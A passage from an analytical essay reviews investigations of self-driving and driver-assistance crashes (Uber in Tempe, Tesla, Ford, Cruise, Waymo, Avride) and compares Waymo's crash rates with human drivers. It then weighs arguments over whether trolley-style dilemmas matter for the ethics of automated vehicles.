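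Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's pedestrian braking was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The SUV either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

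At least one repair was therefore feasible without any advance in perception. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands, so that both companies' systems could run together. It also changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and to include crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks. When Uber replayed the crash with its September 2018 software, the system correctly classified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The replay is weaker evidence than the track test because Uber was checking its own repairs on a crash it already knew in detail.

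### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. A television show was streaming on her account for the whole drive. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators communicated with the system, but the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash.

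She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The evidence on visibility is against that. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same SUV along the road at night and could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet (about 194 m). The officer was driving at only 5 mph and presumably knew where to look, so an ordinary driver might not have seen a pedestrian from as far away. The NTSB allowed for the bend in the road and judged that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

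It calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of the car leaving the bend, 74 m away. That estimate looks cautious, because full braking takes only about 21 m, so at that speed she would have had roughly 2.7 seconds before she had to brake.

Much of what the NTSB found goes beyond Vasquez's own conduct. People are very poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and the NTSB calls the resulting lapse in attention "automation complacency". Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the automated system driving. Uber relied on human vigilance for the emergencies its software could not handle, in conditions that tend to make people less attentive.

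Uber had also removed some of the protection against such lapses. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each test vehicle, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to a single operator, which let it run more vehicles. Cameras in the cars faced the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

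Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also filled that role, with no experience in safety management. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", as IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports.

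Two more contributing factors lay outside the company. The first was that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk. The NTSB thought methamphetamine had possibly impaired her perception and judgment. The median had signs against crossing, but it also had a brick pattern that looked like a path, which the city later replaced with rocks. The second factor was Arizona's weak oversight. The state required no application from companies that tested with an operator on board. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, many states still lack requirements for managing the risks of such tests.

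Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, as Ryan et al. note in *What's my role?* (2024). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

A 2026 survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, describes the crash as a breakdown between perceiving and acting, compounded by weak oversight. That is a fair summary, since better classification, Volvo's automatic braking, or an attentive operator might each have saved Herzberg.

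### The harms that Uber's braking rules weighed

The crash did not involve a trolley problem, because the car could have braked at any point without sacrificing anyone. The software had mispredicted Herzberg's path for most of the four seconds before it calculated, 1.2 seconds before impact, that it could not avoid a collision within its limits. Even then, it did not have to choose between potential victims.

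Uber's engineers had nevertheless made a choice about harm when they wrote the braking rules. Needless hard braking can injure people, especially if another driver is following closely. In roughly the 18 months before the crash, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these rear-end collisions followed unnecessary braking, but they make Uber's concern easier to understand. The one-second delay reduced the risk that false alarms posed to the operator and following traffic, but increased the risk to anyone who really was in front of the car.

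The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system still under development. The rule against braking to soften a crash is harder to defend. A hazard that has persisted for a full second is less likely to be a false alarm, and if it is real, hard braking will usually reduce the injury. Uber dropped both the delay and the rule after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't show that it could have done without the delay at 45 mph.

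## What later crash investigations found

Since Tempe, investigators have examined driver-assistance systems sold to the public and driverless robotaxis. If competence failures cause most of the preventable harm, these cases should resemble Tempe. This section also covers a case from two years before Herzberg's death because it showed the same weakness.

### Two driver-assistance systems that did not brake

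On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under the trailer of a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car's driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla had not designed the system to identify vehicles crossing the car's path, so neither Autopilot nor the automatic emergency braking slowed the car. The NTSB found that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that Brown was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also faulted Tesla for a design that let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

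The NTSB (2026) reached similar conclusions about two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system. On 24 February 2024, a Ford on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. Eight days later, another Ford hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor BlueCruise braked or steered in the moments before impact.

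The NTSB concluded that overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to both crashes. The system monitors the driver's attention, but it missed glances away from the road and could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Ford also let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise and let them set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit.

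These weaknesses have fairly ordinary fixes. A lower speed cap would reduce the force of a crash even if the driver never looked up. Better monitoring is less certain to help, because a warned driver still has to react in time, so it's hard to say how many of the three deaths it would have prevented.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but still struck her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

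Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the collision. It found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which Cruise had programmed the car to get out of traffic rather than stay put. One of the car's cameras could see the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software did not classify or track her. Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

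The initial impact resembles a trolley case more than the Tempe crash did, since the car may have had no way to avoid hitting the woman once she landed in front of it. But there was no second person it could have hit instead. The car could have avoided dragging her by staying where it was.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not been open with regulators about the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. This organisational failure came after the woman was injured, but it could have delayed a repair that would protect other people.

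### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the best-documented recent failures. Drivers in Texas and other states must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, passing near children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

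NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. Waymo's software included features to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car that had correctly yielded to a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. Perception had worked well enough for the car to stop, but a prediction error triggered a planning rule that would have been sensible if the bus had been trying to move.

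Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The company filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, a formality because the new software was already installed. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The Austin school district had meanwhile documented 19 violations. In one, a Waymo passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car and "while the student was still in the road", according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA official Tanya Topka asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees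 to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

By late January 2026, the Austin count had reached 23, and the district told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August update, at least one other fault must have caused them.

The 12 January incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Shortly before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction on a wide, undivided street in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

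The Waymo sent the company's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind followed it, and nobody was hurt.

Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, the Waymo stopped and requested help when its software could not identify what its sensors had detected. It stayed put until the agent supervising it gave the wrong answer, so fixing the rule about blocking buses could not have prevented this violation. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and the agent's mistake could reflect a poor video image, a badly designed screen, hurry or carelessness.

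On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had remedied the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the software fix was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding and that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

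Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty update was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. NHTSA may have counted later incidents over a much longer period, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if the weekly rate dropped sharply. Still, incidents continued after the fix, so it did not fully solve the problem.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, is harsher. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he counts two failed fixes and estimates that Waymo breaks school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, which he calls a back-of-the-envelope figure. The five human drivers who passed the bus on 12 January broke the law too, but one morning on one street provides very little evidence about how the rates compare.

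### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. The empty car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and ran into the road between that vehicle and a large SUV. The Waymo had been travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

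This account shows no obvious competence failure. The car responded to the girl and was traveling below the 25 mph limit. But it was only about 40 feet (12 m) past a 15 mph zone, a distance it would have covered in under two seconds at 17 mph.

In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the time of day and the children nearby. The agency says it will examine how Waymo intended the car to behave around schools, including whether the car keeps to speed limits.

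Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 12 mph the car would have needed about half the braking distance it needed at 17 mph. It would also have travelled less far before the brakes took hold. The lower speed might have prevented the collision or made it less severe, but driving that slowly past every school would make journeys longer. How slowly a car should pass a school is partly a value choice, so even a car that worked exactly as Waymo intended might not have been cautious enough.

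### Avride and two further Waymo recalls

Avride, which operates robotaxis with Uber, had more ordinary failures. NHTSA opened an investigation into its system on 6 May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, many in Dallas. According to The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents that summarises the agency's file, Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles or their paths, failed to slow for slow or stopped vehicles, and hit stationary objects partly blocking the lane. One person had a minor injury.

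All 16 crashes happened despite a safety monitor in the driver's seat, although some may have left the monitor too little time to intervene. NHTSA thought the cars might be inappropriately assertive and insufficiently competent. Avride said it was having steadily fewer incidents per mile. In August, it recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes or merge without yielding or leaving a safe distance.

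Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 concern planning. On 20 April, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that could do the same. In another recall notice, NHTSA warns that Waymo's cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. In both cases, Waymo first restricted where or when its cars could drive, which can protect people while engineers work on a permanent repair.

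### The cases by type of failure

The following table sorts the cases by what failed. Some appear more than once because it often takes several failures to cause a crash. The sorting is an interpretation, since investigators don't all use these categories.

| Failure | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Tesla, 2016 | The system did not identify a lorry crossing the road |
| Perception | Cruise, 2023 | The software misread the impact and did not track the woman under the car |
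| Prediction | Waymo school buses, 2025 | The software wrongly calculated that the car was blocking the bus |
| Planning | Waymo flood, 2026 | The car detected flood water but did not stop |
| Planning | Waymo construction zones, 2026 | The software could take the car into a closed zone at speed |
| Planning | Avride, 2025–26 | Cars changed lanes without leaving enough room |
| Supervision | Tesla, 2016, and Ford, 2024 | Drivers relied too heavily on driver assistance |
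| Supervision | Waymo in Austin, January 2026 | A remote agent wrongly said the bus had no active signals |
| Organisation | Tesla, 2016, and Ford, 2024 | The companies' designs allowed long inattention or missed it |
| Organisation | Cruise, 2023 | The company misled investigators |
| Organisation | Waymo school buses, 2025–26 | An update introduced a fault, and violations continued after the fix |
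| Not yet settled | Waymo in Santa Monica, 2026 | The car may have been going too fast for the conditions |

As far as the investigators' accounts show, none of these cases involved a choice between victims. The five deaths, including Herzberg's, support the premise about preventable harm particularly well. Each time, the car did not brake for something in front of it, and the person the system relied on to catch its mistakes did not step in. The driverless cars in the table injured people but killed nobody, although this comparison is weak evidence about relative safety because it doesn't account for how far each kind of car drove.

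### Waymo's crash rates

A list of failures can make a safe system look dangerous. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares Waymo's crashes per million miles with the company's estimate for human drivers in the same areas, counting all crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
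|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Over that distance, Waymo would have expected human drivers to have about 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian. Its own cars had seven.

Waymo chose the method, but it described the method in peer-reviewed papers and releases the data so that others can repeat the calculation. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found a large difference. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles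 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The result varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag notes that the Austin figure comes from only about 555,000 miles. The overall human rate would produce about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result substantially.

Human crash records are less complete than Waymo's because drivers don't report many minor crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report even slight damage to NHTSA. Waymo therefore raises its estimate of the human injury-crash rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the estimate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower.

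Empty cars are a subtler problem because their crashes have fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied automated vehicle. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the injury rate rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag figures show the same 82% reduction.

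Other limits are harder to remove. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and measures its cars against all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive person. The 271 million miles are also too few for a reliable comparison of deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles in recent years, which would mean only three or four deaths over that distance.

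The average also combines many versions of the software. Koopman argues that if the school bus failures were new in autumn 2025, the earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave. This is a fair objection to using the average as a guarantee, but the cars still avoided injuries. The school bus violations don't appear in the crash rates because none of them led to a crash.

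If Waymo's estimates are even roughly right, they complicate the premise that competence failures cause most of the preventable harm. Its cars had about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more. In nearly half of Waymo's crashes, one vehicle rear-ended another. The insurance institute found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. So in many of the crashes that Waymo's cars still have, another driver probably ran into them.

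Repairing Waymo's software could have prevented at most 180 of these injury crashes, and probably far fewer. Replacing human drivers prevented several times as many over the same distance. Anything that affects whether the public accepts such cars could therefore matter more than any single repair. This gives some support to Bonnefon and colleagues' argument that dilemmas matter because they affect adoption, although a robotaxi that drives past children getting off a school bus may put people off at least as much as dilemmas do.

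### Why investigators would seldom report a dilemma

The absence of dilemmas from these investigations is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators mostly look for defects. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) put 12 sets of questions to Waymo about school buses. It asked for causes, "failure mechanisms" and "failure modes", and for details of remote assistance and software changes. It did not ask how the software weighs harm to one person against harm to another. It did ask Waymo to explain the decisions that led to each collision or possible violation, so a dilemma could still have come to light, but only if Waymo volunteered it.

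Much of the wider crash data also comes from the companies. Jang analysed 2,450 incidents involving automated vehicles, using a language model to classify the operators' written descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. The model classified only seven of these that way from the operator's description. The federal crash types that Jang used describe how vehicles were moving, such as turning across another's path, so a crash in which a car had chosen between two victims would appear only as one of these types.

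Detailed investigations are more informative, but there are few of them. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists two completed cases, Tempe and a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas, and two open ones, the Austin bus and the Santa Monica collision. None of the six collisions that investigators have reconstructed individually in Tempe, Williston, San Francisco, San Antonio, Philadelphia and Santa Monica involved a dilemma. If they were a random sample in which each crash had a probability p of involving one, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁶, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 39%. Six crashes are therefore enough to reject the idea that most crashes involve dilemmas, but not enough to show that dilemmas are rare. They also aren't a random sample, because agencies pick cases from which they expect to learn something about automation.

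Investigating more crashes individually would still miss choices about risk. If a company programmed its cars to pass cyclists 20 cm closer so that they stayed further from oncoming lorries, then over millions of passes more cyclists and fewer passengers would be injured. An investigator examining one of these crashes would see that the car had clipped a cyclist, perhaps after slightly misjudging the gap, and might reasonably recommend a better sensor. The decision to move the risk onto cyclists would be visible only in the code or in a comparison of many journeys.

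## Whether a real vehicle can face a trolley case

Investigators have not reported a trolley case, and some critics doubt that a working car could ever face one. If they are right, that is a good reason to think work on dilemmas yields little. A trolley case requires an unavoidable collision, control over who is hurt, and certain outcomes, and critics have disputed all three. Some add that modern driving software couldn't apply the lessons of such a case.

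### Whether dilemmas only follow mistakes

In August 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, the research division of Google's parent company, said its cars had never had to choose between a baby stroller and a grandmother. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* quotes him as saying that such a choice would usually mean "you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier". He saw his job as preventing that situation, but if it did arise, the answer was almost always to slam on the brakes.

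He argues that engineers who prevent the earlier mistake also prevent the dilemma. This works well for a car that comes round a bend too fast to stop for two pedestrians, but less well when somebody else makes the mistake. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise robotaxi, and better planning by the robotaxi would not have stopped that driver from hitting her.

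Chatham's evidence is also thin, because his cars had driven only some millions of miles. At the usual US death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.06 deaths in five million miles. Even if dilemmas were as common as road deaths, Chatham's team would not have expected to see one.

In trolley cases, the collision is often unavoidable because the brakes have failed. Brad Templeton, who writes about robot cars, says in *Yikes* that this will never happen. The cars have two braking systems and test them every time they slow down, so they can go in for repair at the first sign of trouble. "Never" is too strong, since both systems rely on the same tyres and neither can do much on ice. Templeton expects the cars to measure their grip constantly and slow down in time, which should work on most icy roads but perhaps not on the first frozen patch.

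### Whether a car could recognise a dilemma

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas and colleagues (2020) call arguments about trolley cases too contrived to be of practical use. They point out that drivers hardly ever face a forced choice between two equally bad options, and they think it would be almost impossible for a car to detect one.

To recognise a trolley case, a car would have to work out that it cannot stop, who is on each possible path, and what would happen to them. Uber's software in Tempe could not consistently classify one woman with a bicycle. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) describes a car that detects three people in the road and two on the pavement. Its sensors view both groups from the side, so they may miss a third and fourth person standing behind the two on the pavement. The people in the road may be young adults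 who would survive a collision that would kill a frail pensioner on the pavement. If they are children, they may jump back onto the pavement as the car swerves towards it.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, adds that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, all of which the Moral Machine varied. A car could in principle look people up in a database, but it would have no time to do so in an emergency, so it would need to gather data on everybody nearby all the time. Davnall considers that a massive breach of privacy.

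This is a convincing case against a car designed to spare an executive instead of a criminal. It is less convincing against a cruder choice, such as between a crowded bus stop and one cyclist, where the car could miscount the crowd by several people and still identify the larger group. The difficulty of recognising dilemmas also weakens Chatham's evidence that they don't occur. A car that cannot recognise a dilemma will not flag it in its logs, so engineers would have to find it by reviewing the incident.

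### Whether the car would still have control

Even a car that recognised a dilemma might be unable to act on it. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) reports the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a collision will seldom be both unavoidable and under the car's control. A car going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision can usually avoid the crash, while one going too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt.

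As a rough calculation, suppose the tyres can accelerate the car by at most a = 8 m/s² in any direction, which is realistic on a dry road. Stopping from speed v takes v²/2a metres. Moving sideways by w metres takes √(2w/a) seconds, or 0.71 seconds for 2 m, and the car travels v√(2w/a) metres forward in that time.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
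| 5 m/s (11 mph) | 1.6 m | 3.5 m |
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 6.3 m | 7.1 m |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 25 m | 14 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 56 m | 21 m |

At about 11 m/s, or 25 mph, a car needs the same distance to stop as to steer clear. Below that speed, a car that is too close to stop is also too close to steer clear, so Himmelreich seems to be right about slow cars. At 45 mph, however, a car could not stop for a person 20 m ahead but could still steer around them.

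Using that control would be dangerous. The calculation overstates how well swerving would work, because it ignores the time the car takes to begin turning. The swerve would also leave the car moving sideways at almost 6 m/s with no grip left for braking. The car would hit the person at about 20 mph if it braked in a straight line, but would reach the pavement at roughly its original speed if it swerved.

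Davnall explains this by the limited grip of a car's tyres. Braking and steering both use that grip, so a car that steers hard must brake less or risk a skid. A sliding tyre grips the road less than a rolling one because kinetic friction is weaker than static friction, and a skidding car may spin and hit something side-on. In one analysis she cites, a driver's risk of dying in a 30 mph impact was 3% from the front but 25% from the driver's side. Speed matters even more for pedestrians, whose risk of death is over five times as high at 50 km/h (31 mph) as at 30 km/h (19 mph).

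Davnall concludes that when no other vehicle is involved, the car should always brake in a straight line. Braking brings the car to a controlled stop, while swerving has an unpredictable outcome, so the apparent dilemma disappears. She admits that enough people in the road might seem to justify swerving towards one person, but doubts that a car could know enough to be sure.

Her conclusion doesn't extend so easily to crashes that another vehicle causes. In a case that Keeling takes from Goodall, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Himmelreich's argument is much weaker here, because the bus keeps coming even if the car is doing 15 mph with full control of its steering and brakes. Davnall accepts that braking, even to a halt, does little to soften a head-on collision with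 a much heavier vehicle.

So a car can be under control and still be unable to avoid a crash. The bus case is an imperfect trolley case, though, because the car's own passengers are in danger either way. Nyholm and Jilles Smids give a closer example, in which a heavy truck heads straight for a car with five passengers. The car can escape only by mounting the pavement, where it will hit an elderly pedestrian. Even here, the outcomes are uncertain, because the truck's driver might regain control, and Davnall notes that braking would give the driver more room to do so.

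UN Regulation 157, which applies to cars that can keep themselves in lane without constant human supervision, already covers this kind of choice. As Hölzer explains, it lets these cars take evasive action only if this is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users. The car must also not hit anyone on its new path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage. A car that obeyed this rule would not drive into the pedestrian to save its five passengers.

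Hölzer wants braking to be the default in every crash scenario. He works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he writes in a personal capacity, and a simple default would be convenient for carmakers. Braking is probably still the safest policy in most emergencies. But in the truck case it is a choice about who bears the risk, because it exposes the five passengers to likely death to spare the pedestrian. If the truck case can happen, a braking rule resolves the dilemma but doesn't show that it is unreal.

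### Whether an unreal case can be relevant

Keeling thinks trolley cases would matter even if cars never met one. He sets out the opposing argument like this:

1. Trolley cases are relevant to dilemmas in which somebody must come to harm and the car must choose how to distribute it.
2. Automated vehicles will not encounter such dilemmas.
3. Therefore, trolley cases are irrelevant to the question of which values designers should build into the cars.

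The conclusion does not follow without the further premise that a type of case is relevant only if cars will meet it on the road, and Keeling thinks that premise is false. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No real gas is like that, yet the law accurately describes the behavior of many real gases. Keeling hopes that trolley cases can similarly show how one property of an act, such as causing harm, affects whether the act is permissible.

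Keeling applies this to an early version of the paper by De Freitas and colleagues, which said that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. He uses two familiar cases to test the idea that only harm matters: Foot's runaway tram, which he calls Trolley Driver, and the surgeon who could cut up one patient to save five, which he calls Transplant. If only the amount of harm mattered, the driver would have to steer towards the one workman and the surgeon would have to operate. Most people think the driver may turn but the surgeon must not kill, so they must care about something besides the number of deaths, such as Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to help them.

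The surgeon case doesn't involve driving, so Keeling adds one that does. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, he will slide into the crowd and kill several people. If the car accelerates into him, it will kill him but deflect him from the crowd. A rule that minimised harm would require the car to hit him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because there seems to be a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it.

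This is a good objection to pure harm minimisation, but it is a little unfair to De Freitas and colleagues. Someone can say that avoiding harm is a driver's main safety goal and still believe that other things matter morally. The comparison with gases is also weaker than it looks. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law and correct for it, but nobody can measure whether an act is permissible, so it is hard to tell when a verdict on an ideal case is no longer a good guide to a real one. Keeling answers that the burden is on critics to show that killing and letting die matter in a radically different way on real roads.

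The distinction may also apply to few real crashes. Davnall points out that the classic cases usually offer a choice between acting and doing nothing, whereas a car in an emergency will brake whichever way it steers. Whether it hits five people in its lane or one on the pavement, it has killed somebody. The motorcyclist case is different because the danger to the crowd does not come from the car.

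Trolley cases also leave out responsibility. Nyholm notes that when philosophers teach the trolley problem, a student often asks whether pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley would mean going to jail, and the teacher tells the student to set that aside. On a real road, it matters a great deal whether somebody caused the danger by driving recklessly. Keeling replies that a trolley case need not cover everything that matters, since killing somebody is still relevant even if blame is too. That is true, but the two may interact. If the motorcyclist had been racing through traffic, some people would be more willing to let the car ram him, and we could not learn that from a case that leaves out blame.

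### Driving as a series of uncertain decisions

The certainty of the outcomes is the least realistic part of a trolley case. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which studies such cases, concedes that they greatly exaggerate the decisions cars will face in everyday use, and recommends studying more practical choices, such as how aggressively to overtake.

Roff's Brookings paper gives the clearest account of what a car does instead. She starts from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a machine that acts step by step. The machine is in some state, chooses an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. It knows its state exactly, as a chess program knows where every piece is. A car doesn't have that knowledge, because its sensors have a limited range, other objects block their view, and the scene changes while the computer is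 processing it. Roff therefore uses a partially observed Markov decision process, which works roughly like this:

1. The car holds a belief, which is a probability for each state that the world might be in. It might give a 10% chance that somebody is about to step out from behind a parked van.
2. For each action it could take, it estimates what would probably happen next and what it could do after that.
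3. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
4. It acts, takes new sensor readings and updates its belief.
5. It repeats the process from the new belief.

Suppose that the car's sensors pick up movement near the van. They would do so 80% of the time if somebody was about to step out and 10% of the time if nobody was. The new probability is

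(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

At 47%, the car should certainly slow down. Slowing down has little downside and gives the car time for another reading, which a trolley case doesn't allow. In Roff's model, the car protects the pedestrian mostly in the earlier rounds, which fits Chatham's remark about mistakes.

In 2018, Roff thought cars would most likely use this model. Solving it exactly can take too much computing power, so engineers have to approximate. The end-to-end networks that have since become common may never calculate an explicit belief. But the model is still a good description of the problem any driving system has to solve.

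Nyholm and Smids argue that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes, and that trolley cases are therefore a poor guide to crashes. Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk. Let ω₁, ω₂ and so on be the ways the world might be, and let cr(ωᵢ) be the car's confidence that ωᵢ is the true one. If action a leads to outcome a(ωᵢ) in that world, and u measures how good an outcome is, the car should choose the action with the largest value of

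cr(ω₁)u(a(ω₁)) + cr(ω₂)u(a(ω₂)) + …

Uncertainty affects the confidence terms, but someone still has to define the utility function u before calculating expected utility. Keeling thinks trolley cases help with this because they show which features of an outcome u should include.

Suppose a man has run into the road. If the car brakes, he has a 30% chance of dying. If it swerves, it has a 20% chance of killing a woman on the pavement. If the two deaths count equally, the expected losses are 0.3 and 0.2, and the car should swerve. If killing the woman counts as twice as bad because she had nothing to do with the danger, the losses are 0.3 and 0.4, and it should brake. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so better sensors could not settle the matter.

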